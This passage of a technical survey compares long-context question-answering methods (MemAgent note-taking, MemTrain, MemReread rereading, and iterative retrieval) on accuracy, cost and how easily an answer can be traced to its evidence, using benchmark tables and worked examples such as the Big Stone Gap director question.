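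When the search finds all the evidence, its effect on performance depends on the model. Banerjee and colleagues compared complete search results with ordinary NoLiMa inputs of about the same length. GPT-5 did about equally well with both, GPT-4o usually did better with the search results, and GPT-4.1 did worse with them at all five lengths. Each comparison used only a few cases.

### Reading in pieces and keeping notes

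MemAgent, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the search step. It reads a text in chunks of about 5,000 tokens and rewrites its notes after each one:

new notes = model(question, old notes, next chunk)

The notes are limited to about 1,000 tokens. After the last chunk, the model answers from the notes alone. It processes at most about 8,000 tokens at once, and its total computation grows linearly with the length of the text. An input of 896,000 tokens takes about 175 steps.

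MemAgent learns to take notes through reinforcement learning on multi-hop questions. *MemTrain* (Li, Xing et al., 2026) adds an earlier training stage that needs no questions. The model reads 150 joined Wikipedia passages in chunks, with every occurrence of one name or number blanked out, and fills in the blank from its notes. It also stops partway through, returns to an earlier chunk with a different word blanked out, and tries to restore that word using its notes. This rewards the model for keeping facts that the final answer may not need.

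The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions padded to different lengths.

| Method | 7K tokens | 28K | 112K | 448K | 896K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | 53.12 | 35.16 | 10.16 | 1.56 | 0.00 |
| MemAgent | 64.06 | 62.50 | 55.47 | 46.88 | 41.41 |
| MemTrain, then MemAgent | 76.56 | 77.34 | 70.31 | 64.84 | 68.75 |

When the input grew from 28,000 to 896,000 tokens, MemAgent's score fell by 21.09 points, while the score of the version with MemTrain fell by 8.59. The longer input requires about 170 more rewrites of the notes. If every rewrite within each system were equally likely to lose a needed fact, the risk per rewrite would be about 0.24 percent for MemAgent and 0.07 percent with MemTrain.

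The advantage on long inputs is less clear for Qwen3-4B, the other model in the study. It lost 14.9 points over the same range with MemAgent alone and 13.3 with MemTrain, although MemTrain raised its accuracy at most lengths. The scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per length and a standard error of about 4 points. The first row is also a weak baseline, since a model of this size does poorly on long inputs, so it doesn't show how notes compare with full reading by a strong model.

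### Facts that become relevant later

A model that takes notes as it reads has to select what to keep before it has processed the rest of the text. Li and colleagues give an example in which the question is where in New York the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk describes Adriana Trigiani as a writer and film director based in Greenwich Village but doesn't mention the film, and the model trained only with MemAgent leaves her out of its notes. The second chunk names Trigiani as the film's director. By then the model has lost the location, and it replies that the answer cannot be determined.

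The model that also had MemTrain kept Trigiani's location in its first notes, with a remark that nothing yet linked her to the film. It could then combine the two facts and give the right answer.

The Velmouth question has the same problem if Passage B comes before Passage A. When the model reads that Edith Marlow grew up in Harnwick, it hasn't yet read that she designed the library. If the two passages are in random order, this happens half the time. Noting every fact that might matter works in a short text, but a large case file might mention hundreds of people and their home towns, far more than 1,000 tokens of notes can hold.

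Reading the text again can recover a fact missing from the model's notes. In *MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the model checks its notes after the first pass. If something is missing, the model writes a narrower question, such as "Where did Edith Marlow grow up?", and rereads the whole text to answer it. It adds the answer to its notes and can repeat the process up to three times.

The table compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on HotpotQA and tested on 2WikiMultiHopQA, with other methods that use Qwen3-4B and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model.

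| Method | 8K tokens | 32K | 128K | 512K | 1M | Average of 8 lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.7 | 70.3 | 53.1 | 40.6 | 25.8 | 56.8 |
| RAG, one search | 43.8 | 36.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 | 28.9 | 36.1 |
| MemAgent | 68.0 | 43.8 | 39.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| MemReread | 70.3 | 59.4 | 54.7 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 58.4 |

MemReread averaged higher than DeepSeek only because of its results on the two longest inputs. At 256,000 tokens and below, DeepSeek averaged about 2 points higher. MemReread's small model had also trained on similar questions. Even so, reading in pieces seems to preserve accuracy at lengths where a much stronger model loses most of it.

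Much of MemReread's gain may come simply from reading the text again. When Ji and colleagues gave the model four copies of the text in a row, without narrower questions, it averaged 54.4 percent. When the model reaches Passage B in the second copy, its notes can already contain Marlow's name.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding system, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when the context window fills up and also search the earlier text for details that the notes left out. This could help in the *Big Stone Gap* case, because the model could search for Trigiani once it knew her name.

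### Searching again after the first hop

Repeated search addresses the same problem in RAG. After the first search returns Passage A, the model can search for "Edith Marlow childhood", which closely matches Passage B.

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot et al., 2026) tested this with 11 models on chemistry questions of one to four hops. In one condition, each model could search up to five times, receiving ten passages each time. Before each new search, it wrote down what it had established. In a second condition, it received the gold passages all at once, usually no more than about 750 tokens. Astaraki and colleagues repeated the second condition for three models with an instruction to reason step by step.

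| Model | No passages | Gold passages | Gold passages with step-by-step prompt | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 39.8 | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 73.9 | not tested | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 71.7 | not tested | 80.9 |

Every model scored higher with repeated search than with the gold passages, but the step-by-step prompt produced about four fifths of the gain for the three models that received it. Astaraki and colleagues attribute the remaining 3 to 4 points to searching and reasoning in stages. The searches may also have returned useful text beyond the gold passages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of working in stages.

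Repeated search still failed sometimes because the model never retrieved the passage for the last hop, stopped too early, or combined the right passages incorrectly. Mistral Large solved 13.8 percent of the questions only with repeated search, but with that method it failed on about 11 percent that it had answered correctly from the gold passages.

These gold inputs were short, so the study doesn't compare searching with reading a long text. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) comes closer to that comparison, using 20 difficult research questions and a growing collection of documents. GPT-5's accuracy fell as it received more documents directly, and only systems that worked in repeated steps stayed accurate with more than 100. The paper's own method, which lets GPT-5 examine the documents with code and call itself on parts of them, answered all 20 questions correctly with 1,000 documents.

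*PolitNuggets* (2026) found that recall from long inputs is a weak predictor of success at repeated search. Results for two of the strongest models of 2026 fit this finding. On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web research, OpenAI reports 91.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 90.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra led by more than 22 points on MRCR with inputs of up to a million tokens. A model that searches can work from small selections of text, so it may not need to handle a million tokens well.

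### What each method costs

RAG with a single search is by far the cheapest method. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), answering a question from full documents took about 248,000 input tokens and cost 11.8 cents on average, while RAG took about 8,400 tokens and cost less than half a cent. GPT-6 Astra's standard price is $10 per million input tokens, so a million-token case file costs about $10 to read, while ten chunks of 256 tokens cost less than 3 cents. Several questions about the same file can cost less than $10 each because OpenAI charges separate rates for text it has already processed and stored.

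Repeated search costs more than a single search, and the amount varies widely. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports these results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- On BRIGHT, a set of difficult search tasks, the model ranked a correct document first 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.4 percent for a single search. It used 52,300 tokens per question, 2.6 times as many.
- On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, it answered 92 percent of questions correctly, close to the 94 percent it reached when given the right evidence. This took 114,800 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many as a single search.

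The FinanceBench figure is about the size of a whole document set in AA-LCR. For a collection that small, repeated search may save no tokens compared with reading everything once. Open-ended web research can use far more tokens. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a GPT-5 system averaged 491 steps per BrowseComp question, and its coordinating model processed 21.75 million tokens, including text it read more than once.

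Better control of the search also costs more. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) has the model keep a list of missing information and answer once the list is empty. This was more accurate than another search agent but cost 0.64 cents per MuSiQue question instead of 0.34. Rereading also slows memory agents. MemReread takes three to four times as long as MemAgent, though a version that rereads only the best-matching eighth of the chunks takes 1.4 times as long and still averages 53.1 percent.

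### Tracing an answer to its evidence

Repeated search leaves the most useful record for someone checking an answer. A log of the queries and results shows whether the model received Passage B, and whether it searched for Marlow before or after her name appeared in the results. Notes are harder to check, because each rewrite can change the wording of a fact or omit the page it came from. When a model reads everything at once, its citations and written reasoning may be the only guide to what it used.

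Shorter inputs also seem to make citing easier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly with complete citations on 26 percent of the news questions when it read four chunks and on 8 percent when it read the full articles. But the four chunks contained all the evidence for only 14 percent of questions, so the scoring must have counted some citations as complete when they covered only the facts that the search returned.

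A search log shows only that a passage was available. GPT-5 answered 45 percent of the chemistry questions without any passages, so it could retrieve the right evidence for many of them and still answer from memory. Changing the town in Passage B would test whether a search system uses the passage, as it would for a model that reads the whole file.
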